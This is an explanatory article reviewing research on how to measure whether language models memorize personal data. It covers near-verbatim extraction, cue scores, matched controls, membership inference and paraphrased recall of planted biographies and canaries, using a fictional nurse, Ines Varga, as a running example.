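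Suppose the training data contains the invented sentence "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". Given "Alice's ID is", the model outputs 000 000 000, so it appears to have retained none of the ID. But if someone corrects the first digit to 1, the model continues with 23 456, then outputs 6 instead of 7. After that correction, it finishes with 89. Only two of the nine digits needed correcting, so *k* is 2 and *n* is 9.

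An attacker wouldn't know which digits to correct, but could try every possibility. If each digit is one token, there are 2,998 ways to change up to two of the model's choices and let it fill in the rest:

$$1 + 9 \times 9 + 36 \times 9^2 = 2{,}998$$

A nine-digit number has 9 places for a single correction and 36 pairs of places for two, with 9 other digits to try at each place. A model that gets one or two digits wrong would fail the exact-match test, but it would still have narrowed the search from a billion possible numbers by a factor of more than 300,000.

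Chen and Shokri applied the measure to 7,000 passages from the Pile, including code, mathematics, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, none of which contained sensitive data. They used the last ten tokens of each passage as the suffix and everything before them, always more than 100 tokens, as the prefix. Pythia 6.9B got all ten tokens right for 10.5% of the passages. Chen and Shokri describe the other 89.5% as partially memorized.

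That use of "memorized" is too broad. The 89.5% includes every passage with at least one wrong token, even the few with all ten wrong. The most common results were four or five errors, and a model that has learned English can often guess half the words in a sentence it has never seen. Even a perfect score is weak evidence of memorization when the suffix is only ten tokens long. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token suffixes from unseen Wikipedia articles about 24% as often as those from its training data. With 50-token suffixes, it almost never completed the unseen ones.

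Passages with only one or two errors make up 18.7% of the total, nearly twice as many as those with none, but an exact-match metric treats them the same as passages with ten errors. Chen and Shokri also developed a decoding method that steers the output towards training text by comparing the model with a smaller one, and it recovered some of these passages. The average number of errors fell as the models got larger. It was about three for code and mathematics and about five for most other text, which may reflect how predictable code is as well as how much of it the models had memorized.

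### Altered copies in the training data

Near copies also matter during training. A model is more likely to memorize a text that appears many times, so developers often remove duplicates before training. If they look only for exact duplicates, they leave in altered copies, such as the agency reports that local news sites often run with a new opening or a few cuts.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment on how much altered copies contribute to memorization. The researchers planted passages in a model's training data, repeating some exactly and replacing some tokens in each copy of others. They used membership inference, which tries to decide whether a text was in the training data, and scored it by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a passage from the training data above one that was not in it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

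| What the training data contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy of the passage | 0.59 |
| Ten copies, with about a third of the tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| Ten copies, with four tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Replacing four tokens made almost no difference. Even with a third of the tokens replaced, the altered copies left a clearer trace of the original passage than a single exact copy did. The model had apparently pieced the passage together from fragments the copies shared, which explains the term "mosaic".

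If ten websites ran slightly different versions of the article about Ines, each version would therefore strengthen the model's memory of the others. A developer who counted exact duplicates would find one copy of each and might conclude that the article was at low risk. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could get the model to write out the article, though. An AUC of 0.68 means only that the model's probabilities carry a faint statistical trace of the passage.

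### A true paraphrase and a false diagnosis

All these measures compare strings of tokens, regardless of what the strings mean. Suppose an auditor gives a model the start of the newspaper's sentence, "Doctors told Ines Varga in 2019 that she", and compares two possible outputs with the original ending. The distances below count whole words to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Ending | Edit distance | Is the diagnosis right? |
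|---|---|---|
| had epilepsy, and she has not driven since | 0 | Yes |
| had asthma, and she has not driven since | 1 | No |
| suffers from epileptic seizures and no longer drives | 8 | Yes |

The paraphrase discloses everything that the newspaper did, but its edit distance of 8 is the largest possible between two eight-word texts, and an unrelated text could score the same. The ending with the false diagnosis is one edit away, so a near-verbatim test would count it as a success.

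Loosening the cut-off can't solve this, because any cut-off loose enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts "asthma". Using probabilities doesn't help either, because the near-verbatim extraction probability would be zero even if the model gave the true paraphrase every time.

Tolerating small differences causes errors with phone numbers. Suppose a model outputs a ten-digit number with one wrong digit. In a suffix of 50 tokens, that is a single edit, well within the five that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues allow. On the character-based score that Subramani and colleagues used for contact details, the number gets 0.9 out of 1. But dialing it will reach a stranger or a dead line. Even an attacker who knew that exactly one digit was wrong would have 90 other numbers to try.

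## When does a correct output not show memory?

Suppose someone gives a model the prompt "Ines Varga, Tarn Valley Hospital, email:" and it outputs ines.varga@tarnvalleyhospital.example. The address is correct, but none of the three training documents about her contains it. The prompt supplied her name and employer, and the model had trained on many thousands of addresses that join a first name, a surname and an employer's domain. A test that only checks whether the output is right would count this guess as memorization.

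### Email addresses that follow from a name

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how often a correct email address or phone number could be a guess of this kind. They tested three multilingual models from the mGPT family in 32 languages. All three had trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages, so the researchers could look up what the training data contained. They collected roughly 50,000 email addresses and a similar number of phone numbers from mC4. For each one, they gave the model the 100 tokens that preceded it and used greedy decoding. They counted a hit if the model's next 15 tokens contained the whole address or number.

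They also calculated how much of each answer the prompt gave away. Their cue score takes the longest unbroken run of characters that the prompt *p* shares with the target *s*, and divides its length by the length of the target:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest common run of } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}$$

The calculation ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, it scores the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leaves out endings such as ".com", and averages the two scores, weighted by the length of each part. For a phone number, it compares only the digits.

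The address in the example above has a cue score of 1 because the prompt contains both parts in full. If the hospital used ivarga@tvh.example instead, the longest run that "ivarga" shares with the prompt would be "varga", which is five of its six characters. "Tvh" would share only single letters with the prompt, or one of its three characters. The cue score would be the weighted average, (5 + 1)/9, or 0.67.

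| Weights in the model | Target | Hits | Hit rate | Average cue score, hits | Average cue score, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 560 million | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 13 billion | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

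Luo and colleagues then recalculated the hit rates using only targets with a cue score below a set limit. They call what remains cue-resistant memorization. With a limit of 0.5, the email hit rate fell to nearly zero in every language. Phone hits depended even more on strong cues. Many prompts already contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed from the target by a digit or two. French pages had many such numbers, and they account for half of the largest model's 118 phone hits.

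The researchers also removed the original context and asked for details by name, with prompts such as "The email of [name] is". Across six wordings, the largest model got 172 email addresses right, or 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of which closely matched the person's name. Only three of the 172 were also among those it reproduced when given the original context. If the model had stored these addresses, one would expect much more overlap.

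A high cue score shows that a model could have guessed an address, not that it did. Stronger evidence comes from a control, for which the researchers collected 16,826 further examples whose addresses did not appear in the training data. At each level of cue, the models got these right almost as often as the ones they had trained on, so training on a particular address made little difference to whether a model could produce it. There could still be a small difference within the sampling error. By a rough calculation, a sample of this size couldn't rule out that the largest model had retained about 80 of the addresses.

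The detailed results include exceptions. The largest model reproduced an English phone number with a cue score of 0.20, a Swedish one with 0.33, and a Belarusian email address with 0. These are the best candidates for retention, but the model could have guessed even an answer with a score of 0. Belarusian uses the Cyrillic alphabet, so a name in the prompt shares no characters with the same name in a Latin-alphabet email address. The score also fails to match the initials "tvh" to Tarn Valley Hospital.

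These results may not apply to other models or other facts. The largest model tested has 13 billion weights, and hit rates rise with model size. The sample also favours guessable addresses. When a page named several people, the researchers kept it only if one name clearly belonged to the address, for example because it matched the part before the @ sign. They repeated the test on the Enron emails with GPT-J, an English model with 6 billion weights. Its 333 hits had an average cue score of 0.77, against 0.55 for misses, which is a weaker separation than in the first test. Facts such as Ines's diagnosis also differ from her email address because nobody can work them out from her name.

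Luo and colleagues also conclude that the practical privacy risk is limited, but this doesn't follow from showing that the models guess. A stranger who wants to harass Ines can use a correct address however the model produced it. Whether the model memorized or guessed the address matters more for choosing a remedy. Removing the address from the training data may help if the model memorized it, but will change nothing if the model guessed it, in which case the developer would have to block the output.

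### Comparing a passage with text the model never trained on

A cue score only detects the cues its designer thought of. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues propose a more general check, which they call a matched comparison. They run the same test on controls, which are comparable texts that were not in the training data. Whatever makes a passage easy to guess should make the controls easy to guess too.

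One test for memorization searches for an odd-looking prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. A slightly looser version of this test found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B output a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But it also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. That prompt contained several of Brunson's own words. The test therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, although the model may well have done so.

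To turn the comparison into a statistical test, one gives every passage a score, such as its extraction probability. Then one counts how many of the *N* controls score at least as high as the passage *s*. The result is a conformal *p*-value:

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model memorized a passage from the newspaper article about Ines. The auditor collects 99 control passages of the same length from articles that the same newspaper published after the model's training data ended, and accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. If three controls score at least as high as the passage about Ines, the *p*-value is (1 + 3)/100, or 0.04, and the auditor can claim memorization. If five do, it is 0.06 and the auditor can't. The passage therefore has to score higher than the fifth-highest control.

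If the model had not trained on the article and the controls are comparable, the passage about Ines would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top five 5% of the time. This holds however the scores are distributed.

The test needs enough controls. With 99, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.01, so an auditor who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999. The false-positive rate applies to each passage separately, so an auditor who uses a 5% rate to test 1,000 passages the model has not memorized should expect about 50 false claims of memorization.

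Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after the data ended. Given a 50-token prefix, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, but the controls implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%. Guessing could therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions, although the test can't identify which ones. When the suffix was 50 tokens long, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single control, which contained text from the training data.

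They also repeated the comparison using probabilities. To keep false positives to about 0.1%, they had to require a probability above 0.95 for a 10-token suffix, but only 0.0000089 for a 50-token suffix. After they subtracted the false-positive rate, 1.06% of the short suffixes and 2.64% of the long ones counted as memorized, even though the shorter test had produced many more matches.

This is a problem for personal facts, most of which are short. But length is only a rough guide to how easily a model can guess something. A model can often predict ten tokens of an encyclopedia entry from the previous sentence, but few prompts give away a phone number. The model would therefore assign very low probabilities to control phone numbers, and a number could pass the test with a modest probability. A diagnosis is harder to test, because the controls would have to be sentences about comparable patients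 with equally strong hints of the illness.

The test's accuracy depends on its controls. A 2024 entry may describe events and people that no earlier text mentions, which would make it harder to complete than an older entry even if the model had memorized neither. The threshold would then be too low, and the true false-positive rate would be higher than the stated one. Training text among the controls can instead raise the threshold and make the test more cautious.

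### Memorized passages that nobody could extract

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues used a different procedure. They paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They first removed quotations of older text from the later books, because *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly trained on. They then scored overlapping passages throughout both books in each pair and set the threshold at the highest score in the later book. This procedure has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because it uses one control book per pair rather than a random sample.

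The thresholds ranged from 10<sup>-27</sup> to 10<sup>-21</sup>. These numbers look absurdly small, but each is a product of 50 probabilities. A suffix with a probability of 10<sup>-27</sup> has a geometric mean of about 0.29 per token:

$$\left(10^{-27}\right)^{1/50} \approx 0.29$$

At these thresholds, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorized, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. Most of this text would never appear in practice. A 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10<sup>-21</sup> would require about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With at most 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text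 that passes the matched comparison and that someone could extract with a realistic number of attempts.

Counting only high-probability passages as memorized is sensible for books, but it would be a mistake for text about a person. A 50-token passage can have a tiny probability because many wordings around a fact are plausible, even when the model gives the two or three tokens of the fact a probability near 1.

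A passage that fails the test may still be memorized. Another prompt might bring it out, or the controls may be so predictable that even a memorized passage can't outscore them. Cooper and colleagues state that the test limits false positives but provides no information about false negatives. If the passage about Ines gets a *p*-value of 0.30, the auditor has no evidence that the model memorized it, but can't conclude that it didn't.

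### Text that came back after deletion

Controls are an indirect way to find out what training on a passage contributes. A direct way is to delete the passage and train the model again. Ken Liu and colleagues did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*:

1. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
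2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded which ones it completed exactly for the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598.
3. They deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and tested it on the deleted passages.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage, they removed 31% of the training data, and the new model still completed about 1% of the passages.

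A search of the original training data for a few of the passages that had survived exact deletion found near copies of all of them. Other survivors were easy to predict, such as sequences of Roman numerals. One of the passages came from a website that sells family crests. The prefix included a question about where the Irish McSweeney family came from, and the model continued with "What is the Irish McSweeney family crest and coat of arms?" The site has the same page for many surnames, so the model could match 25 tokens exactly, including a surname, without having retained anything about any McSweeney. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated this experiment's design with a smaller OLMo 2 model, also found that many of the passages the model completed were software licences and other boilerplate.

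In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts too recent to be in the models' training data and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After a little further training on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could reproduce one of the originals exactly, though it had never trained on an intact copy.

Cooper and colleagues disagree with people who take these results to mean that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They argue that a near copy of a training passage is, for practical purposes, part of the training data, so a model that completes a deleted passage because it trained on near copies has memorized the passage. They add that the failure of one procedure doesn't undermine claims based on another that uses proper controls.

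The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Liu and colleagues found that exact completion and presence in the training data mostly coincided, and they mainly criticized defining presence by shared runs of tokens. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines a writer who gets a court order to inspect 10 trillion tokens of training data. A text search for the writer's article would miss a paraphrase or a translation.

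Cooper and colleagues treat near copies as the same text, which is right for reprints of the newspaper article about Ines. If a model learned her diagnosis from a slightly altered copy, it has retained her diagnosis, and deleting the original will not remove it. But their definition works less well for templates. Two pages about different surnames, or two pages of race results, may differ by only a few tokens, so the definition would count a page about one runner as training data about another. With personal data, the auditor has to check that the near copy is about the same person.

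### The effect of one passage on a model

Morris and colleagues try to separate memorization from general knowledge by measuring both in bits. They compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of language and the world. A passage is memorized to the extent that the model predicts it better than the reference does:

$$\text{bits memorized} = \log_2 \frac{\max(P_{\text{model}},\, P_{\text{reference}})}{P_{\text{reference}}}$$

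Suppose the prompt is "Ines Varga has". If the reference model gives "epilepsy" a probability of 1/64 and the model being tested gives it 1/2, the tested model has memorized log₂ 32, or 5 bits. If the prompt also mentions her seizures, both models might give "epilepsy" a probability of 1/2, for a result of 0 bits. This measure suits short facts because it counts only information that the prompt and general knowledge don't supply. But the reference model must not have learned about Ines from its training data. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on more data, including the data under test. Those models may have retained the same facts, which would make the measure too low.

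They also trained models on increasing amounts of deduplicated text and compared extraction from training passages and unseen passages. As the amount of training data grew, the share of training passages that the models completed fell until it matched the share for unseen passages. They conclude that, at that point, general knowledge explains every successful extraction. Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen passages could include near copies of training text. The result is also limited because it describes averages over carefully deduplicated text, while real training data contains plenty of repetition.

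Counterfactual memorization isolates the effect of training most directly. It is the difference between how well models predict a passage *x* when they have trained on it and when they haven't:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{score on } x \mid \text{trained with } x] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score on } x \mid \text{trained without } x]$$

The averages run over many models, each trained on a different random part of the data. Comparing them removes the effect of guessing, because a model can guess equally well whether or not it was trained on the document. But training many models is far too expensive at the largest sizes, where even one training run costs a great deal. The results can also be misleading about a person. If ten websites reprinted the article about Ines, removing any one copy would barely change the model, so each would score close to zero even if the model could recite her diagnosis.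 To measure what the model retains about her, one would have to remove every document that mentions her.

Membership inference tries only to tell whether a passage was in the training data, and it can start from a finished model. The simplest attack checks whether the model predicts the passage unusually well. Stronger attacks compare the model with others trained with or without the passage, so, like counterfactual memorization, they require training additional models.

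Attacks that need little compute barely work on large models. Luo and colleagues tried eight of them on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses. Each attack's average AUC was between 0.50 (chance) and 0.60. When they set the attacks to flag 1% of unseen passages by mistake, the attacks caught only 1.3% to 1.7% of the largest model's training passages. Morris and colleagues use a formula to predict that the simplest attack does no better than chance on an average passage once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. They checked the formula on their own, fairly small models, and its predictions were mostly close. Their recent example, an 8-billion-weight model, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight.

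Results for average passages may not hold for unusual or often-repeated ones, and these failures don't show that the models retained nothing. In some of the small models that Morris and colleagues trained, membership inference was almost perfect (0.97 out of 1), although they couldn't extract a single passage. Even perfect membership inference would only establish whether the newspaper article was in the training data. The model could have trained on the article without retaining Ines's diagnosis, or learned the diagnosis from another page that reported it in different words.

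## Can a model state a fact about a person in words it never saw?

If someone asks whether Ines Varga has a neurological condition and the model outputs "Yes, epilepsy", it may have learned her diagnosis from the newspaper, or it may have guessed. Researchers can rarely tell which with a real person, because they don't know how often a fact appeared in the training data or in how many wordings, and the model may be able to infer it from other facts. The main experiments on paraphrased recall therefore use invented people and events. Researchers write about them, train a model on the writing, and then ask it for the facts in different words.

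### One wording or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 people. A program drew each detail independently and at random, except the city where the person worked, which depended on the employer. It picked each birth date from 67,200 possibilities, and details such as the university from lists of roughly 100 to 1,000 options, so a blind guess at someone's university would be right no more than about 1% of the time. Zucchet and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, later adapted the biographies because a model can't work out one fact from the others, so a correct answer shows recall rather than reasoning.

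Allen-Zhu and Li then varied how the biographies were written. In the simplest version, each person had one biography. In others, each person had several biographies in different wordings, or the sentences came in a random order, or the full name replaced "he" and "she". After training a model on the biographies, they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about some of the people and tested it on questions about the rest. The fine-tuning taught the model how to answer such questions, but it could learn the answers about the remaining people only from their biographies.

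In their companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly when trained on a single biography per person, and over 96.6% when trained on five differently worded and shuffled biographies per person.

A likely explanation is that when the sentence about the university always follows the same sentences about the birth date and birthplace, the model can learn to predict the university from those sentences without linking it to the person's name. If the order and wording keep changing, only the name reliably predicts the university, so the model has to learn the link. A question contains the name but not the rest of the biography, so the model can answer it only if it has learned that link.

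A single wording doesn't always have this effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions and answers into the training data from the start, accuracy on the other people exceeded 85%, even with one biography each. They consider this less practical than fine-tuning afterwards. But ordinary web text includes plenty of questions and answers, so a real model's training probably falls between the two set-ups. The 9.7% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone mentioned once on the web.

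Chat models go through further training between learning a fact and answering questions about it. In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, Sander, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) reproduced this sequence by fine-tuning models on invented biographies containing personal details, then training them to follow instructions. They then tried to extract the details in several ways. Models that were better at reproducing the biographies word for word did not necessarily leak more in chat, but those better at processing and using their knowledge leaked more easily, even when they were smaller. Some attributes were also easier to extract than others.

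These results contradict the common assumption that more memorization always means less privacy. They make sense if, to leak a fact in chat, a model must both retain it and be able to turn it into an answer. An exact-match metric doesn't measure that second ability, which developers work hard to improve. Google reported lower memorization rates for Gemma 3 than for Gemma 2, but the newer models could still reveal more facts in conversation.

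### How much the questioner already knows

Results from small models trained almost entirely on biographies may not carry over to models trained on the web. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) therefore planted biographies in ordinary web text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights from scratch, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and training set size, they trained a standard model on web text alone and another on the same text with the planted material, which made up at most 0.08% of the tokens.

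The researchers decided at random whether each biography would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. With text found on the web, it is hard to tell whether a model reproduces a sentence because the sentence is simple or because the model trained on it many times. Random assignment separates these explanations, since the biographies with many copies are no simpler on average than those with few. The biographies with zero copies serve as controls. They also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted texts, so that the copy counts would be accurate.

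Some of the biographies came from the opening sentences of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, which describe the real people who brought the cases. The rest were fictional. A program filled in a template with a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a long random identifier. One of the fictional people is Dora Sloan, and the researchers tried to extract her university with four kinds of prompt:

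| What the attacker knows about Dora | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Everything except her university | The whole biography, with a gap for the university |
| Everything that comes before her university | The biography up to "Dora is an alumni of" |
| Her name and nationality | "Dora Sloan is from the United States. Dora is an alumni of" |
| Her name | "Dora Sloan is an alumni of" |

They scored the prompts in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct answer and nine wrong ones (fourteen for email addresses), so guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. In the other version, the model had to generate the answer itself, which was harder. This version can't use the whole biography, because a model generates text only from what comes before the gap.

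When the attacker knew most of the other facts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the missing fact with close to 100% accuracy after only 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the name.

Attackers who already know a lot about a person do best, though they usually have little left to learn. But an insurer or a former partner might know almost everything about Ines except her diagnosis. A stranger who knows only her name would have a much harder time learning it.

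The results also varied by type of detail, so a model may retain one fact from a document and not another:

- **Email addresses** were easy to extract with every kind of prompt. The 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right address 86% of the time for biographies with many copies, even though the wrong options looked very similar.
- **Random identifiers** came out correctly when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but not when it contained only the name. The models continued with a generic statement instead.
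- **Occupations** were unusually hard. Given the name and nationality, the models picked the right one less than half the time, while they picked most other details almost perfectly at high numbers of copies.
- **Nationalities** were partly guessable. Even the standard models, which had never trained on the biographies, could sometimes generate the right one from the name alone.

A longer prompt brought out the random identifiers, so the models' failure to produce them from a shorter one doesn't show that the identifiers were lost. The failure is more like what Allen-Zhu and Li found with single biographies, where the model could not recall the fact from the name. When the prompt contained only the name and nationality, the models also did worse on details that came later in the biography, except for email addresses and identifiers. This suggests the same problem, because a prompt for a later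 detail skips more of the original text and so looks less like anything the model trained on.

### Sixty-four versions of a life

To test whether varied wording would help, Wei and colleagues trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. They replaced each copy of a fictional biography with a different paraphrase from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, so a biography that would have appeared 64 times now appeared in 64 different wordings. A program checked that each paraphrase kept all the personal details.

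The prompts still used the original template's wording, which these models had not trained on, so a correct answer was much better evidence of paraphrased recall than it was for the earlier models.

When the prompt contained everything except the missing fact, the 8-billion-weight model trained on exact copies scored 100% on the multiple-choice test, while the one trained on paraphrases scored 89%. With only the name in the prompt, the model trained on paraphrases did better when the number of copies was high.

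An exact-match metric would therefore rank the wrong model as the greater risk when an attacker knows only a person's name. But this result depended on the model's size and on the test. The smaller model trained on paraphrases yielded no personal details when it had to generate answers.

Varied wording doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the content, either. Wei and colleagues also planted paraphrased questions and answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, but the models trained on them did no better than chance on the original questions. Perhaps a few dozen examples can't teach a model to pick the right option in an exam, which is harder than linking a name to a detail in a biography.

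The models also retained wording separately from meaning. The researchers took pairs of sentences that meant the same thing, such as two versions of a news headline, and planted one of each pair in the training data. With as few as four copies, the models tended to give the planted version a higher probability than the other. A model that had retained only the fact would not be expected to favor the planted version, so a verbatim score partly measures memory of the phrasing.

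All of these results depend on how often a text appears relative to everything else. The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, although the planted texts were the same. If only this rate mattered, a biography with 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would be as exposed as one with 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used to train the recent 8-billion-weight model that Morris and colleagues mention. But this calculation extrapolates well beyond the sizes that Wei and colleagues tested, and larger models memorize from fewer copies.

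A model often retains little from a single mention. Wei and colleagues tried membership inference on the fictional biographies, using the 1-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. The simplest attack had an AUC of 0.51 for biographies with one copy, barely better than chance, but 0.70 with 16 copies, 0.93 with 64 and 1.0 with 256. The finished model had forgotten texts planted only in the first quarter of training, but retained more than usual when they were planted only in the last quarter.

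This is a reason to be careful with experiments that add the personal data by fine-tuning, as Sander and colleagues did. Their results apply better to a company's chatbot fine-tuned on customer records than to a model whose web-sized training set mentions a nurse three times in passing.

### Facts that arrive before the wording

A model can also learn a fact before it can recite any text that contains it. In *FictionalQA*, the researchers had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, invent 100 events and write about each in several styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers used only the questions it couldn't answer without the documents. They then trained several Llama and Gemma models further on a mix of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text.

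Although the models trained only on the documents, they got better at the multiple-choice questions within about 500 training steps, or fewer than five passes through the documents. At that stage, even the strongest models were far from completing the last 50 tokens of every document. An exact-match test at that point would have missed much of what they had learned.

When the fiction was repeated more, making up half or all of the training text, the models appeared to go straight to verbatim memorization, skipping the early stage in which their learning carried over to new text.

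Some of the training documents were plain fact sheets, which listed the people, places and other details of each event under headings. The models memorized these almost perfectly but improved less on the questions than they did with any other kind of document. The training set had only about 66 sheets, so training repeated them far more often than the stories. The experiment therefore can't show whether the format, the lack of variety or the repetition limited the improvement.

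Many records about people look more like fact sheets than stories. If the finding holds for pages of race results, a model might complete the line about Ines Varga word for word and still fail to answer "How old is Ines Varga?" With the newspaper's story about her diagnosis, a model might be able to answer a question about the diagnosis but not reproduce the story word for word, especially if other papers retold it.

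A control in the experiment weakens its main result. For a third of the events, the researchers left every document out of the training data, then tested the models on those events too. Accuracy on these questions rose almost as much as on questions about events in the training data. The models could not have learned the missing facts, but they may have picked up the kinds of names and plots that GPT-4o tends to invent, which would help them rule out wrong options. Only the small gap between the two groups of questions is good evidence of learned facts, so the experiment supports the claim that models learn facts before wording better than it supports any estimate of how many facts they learned.

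### Two scores for one secret

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI measured verbatim and paraphrased recall of the same secrets in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026). They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 canaries, which are invented records that researchers plant in training data to trace later. Each canary looked like an ordinary record but ended with a made-up medication, such as "Mabsartinib", and appeared 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times.

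The researchers fine-tuned two open models on these records, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They then measured how strongly each model predicted the medication after two kinds of prompt. The verbatim prompt was the patient's record, cut off just before the medication. The semantic prompt was a question such as "Which medication starting with 'M' was prescribed to Royce851 Keeling91?" (The record generator adds numbers to its patients' names.)

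They scored the predictions by perplexity, which is the inverse of the model's average probability per token. For a medication *s* of *n* tokens after a prompt *p*:

$$\text{perplexity} = P(s \mid p)^{-1/n}$$

The researchers averaged perplexity over all the canaries on a logarithmic scale. A lower perplexity means more leakage. If a medication's name has four tokens, a perplexity of 1 means the model is certain to output it. A perplexity of 2 means a probability of (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%, and 100 means one in 100 million.

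After direct fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B-Base responded to the verbatim prompt with the correct medication 16% of the time if it had trained on it once, and 99% of the time if it had trained on it 64 times. For gpt-oss-20b, the probabilities were about one in 37,000 and 69%.

Invented medication names can be partly guessable because many end like real drug names. The researchers therefore also ranked each one against 6,300 similar names that they had not planted. Qwen3.5-4B-Base ranked the correct name first for 86% of the canaries, and gpt-oss-20b did so for 73%. Before fine-tuning, neither model ranked the correct name first for any canary, so guessing explains almost none of these results.

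The semantic prompt is a weaker test of recall because it gives away the first letter of the answer. The letter helps single out the planted medication from the many others a patient may take, but it is also the kind of cue that Luo and colleagues measured. A stranger asking what Royce takes wouldn't have it, so the semantic score probably overstates what an ordinary question would reveal. Comparisons between training methods are still fair, because the models got the same cue before fine-tuning.

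The letter could also let a model answer without knowing anything about the patient. There were 100 planted medications, or about four for each letter of the alphabet. Suppose that a model had learned the list of medications but not who took them, and chose evenly among the four that began with "M". The right one would have a probability of 25%. For a four-token name, that is a perplexity of only

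$$0.25^{-1/4} \approx 1.41$$

This would look like a serious leak about Royce, although the model had no idea which of the four he took.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on records from which a filter had removed names, addresses and other identifiers. Comparing both scores, they report that perplexities were generally close to those from direct fine-tuning. If the same was true of the questions, the models were giving the right medication for a named patient even though the filter had removed the name from the record. Unless the filter missed many names, the answer must have come from the letter and the list. A simple control would have been to ask the same question about a different patient. If the model gave "Mabsartinib" just as readily for anyone, its answer about Royce would not be evidence that it had linked the drug to him.

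### When the two scores agree

Zhao and colleagues tried many ways of protecting the records, including differential privacy and several kinds of rewriting, and calculated both scores for each. Over all the methods, the scores agreed well. But when the researchers split the results at a verbatim perplexity of 100, the agreement was much weaker on the side with more leakage:

| Model | Correlation, all methods | Verbatim perplexity below 100 | Verbatim perplexity above 100 |
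|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

At a perplexity of 100 or more, a model has a negligible chance of generating a name of several tokens. Nearly every case in which a verbatim prompt would expose a patient therefore has a perplexity below 100, where the verbatim score is a poor guide to the semantic one. The high overall correlations mostly reflect the difference between methods that let a model learn the secrets and methods that prevent it. Correlations tend to be weaker over a narrower range, which may explain some of the drop below 100, but it can't explain why agreement stayed high above 100.

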